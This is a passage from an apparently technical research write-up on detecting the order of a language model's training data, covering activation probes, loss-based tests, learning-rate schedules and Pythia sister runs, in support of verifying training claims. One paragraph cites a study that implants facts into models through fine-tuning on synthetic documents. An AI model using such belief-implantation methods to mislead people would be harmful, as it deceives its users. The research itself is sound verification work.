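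Random shuffling matters here because probes can exploit any difference between the examples they are trained to separate. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used probes to test whether models treat facts implanted by fine-tuning as true. It included implanted true facts as a control, partly so that the probe could not succeed by detecting training order. The paper suggests that the probe may still have exploited a quirk of wording, since the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text. A probe trained to date documents could likewise learn the style of a data source if the source changed during the run.

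The persistence of the loss signal has been tested more thoroughly than that of the activation signal. During pretraining, the loss signal fades quickly for single passages, but Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the data order trillions of tokens later. Nobody has measured the activation signal over a comparable amount of new text. The loss signal also largely survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When Banaei and colleagues applied the official version of that training to their OLMo 2 model and its twin, 89% of the average effect on inserted documents remained. A data-order test based on loss also needs no training set of dated passages, although converting a loss into an age requires calibration.

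### From separate stages to shuffled web text

Order should be easy to detect in the fine-tuning experiment, because each stage was a solid block of data about its own set of people and the learning rate stayed constant. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, varied both conditions while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on problems written under two incompatible conventions. With a falling learning rate, the share of answers in one convention was between 0.41 and 0.49 for every finely mixed or alternating order, and 0.87 when one convention came entirely before the other. With a constant rate, the alternating orders differed about five times as much as they did with a falling rate. Chen measured only answers and notes that another measure might have carried more information about order. Still, pretraining usually combines shuffled data with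 a falling rate, the combination that left the least trace of order in Chen's results.

Mixing also weakens other traces in activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied signs of a fine-tuning topic that remain in a model's activations. Adding one ordinary pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced these signs significantly. They reveal the topic of the data, not when it was used in training, but the result shows that a trace can depend heavily on how uniform the data is.

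Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction they found existed before fine-tuning, because it was nearly parallel across independent runs. If so, a verifier might find it by fine-tuning a copy of a model in stages, then use it to order the pretraining data. They leave this to future work, and as of October 2026 no one seems to have published a test of it.

The nearest evidence from pretraining again concerns loss. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters on shuffled text, then measured each final model's loss on its training batches in the order it had seen them. Loss on early batches was much like loss on unseen text, but the lowest loss was not always on the latest batches. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its value after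 70% of the run, the final model had the lowest loss on batches from before the drop. When the learning rate declined steadily to zero, loss rose again for batches near the end of the run. Batches from two different points in training can therefore have the same loss, and a verifier with only the final checkpoint could put segments of the training data in the wrong order.

The shape of this curve depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on the quantity

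$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $D$ the total amount of training data in the same units, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. It gives the share of the run over which AdamW in effect averages its updates. Models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters had closely matching curves when $\tau$ and the amount of data per parameter were the same, so a verifier could use a small model to learn where the low point should lie. If a probe merely tracks loss, it will inherit the same ambiguity about dates.

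The Pythia runs that share their starting weights and differ only in data order would allow a direct test. A researcher could train a probe to separate early from late passages in one run and check it on other passages from the same segments. Repeating the procedure with the same labels on a sister run, where those passages came at unrelated times, should give chance accuracy. The probe would also have to beat a classifier that uses only the loss. The test would need many passages, because the 60% accuracy on exact training questions, which the model had presumably trained on five times each, suggests that a single exposure would leave a much weaker signal.
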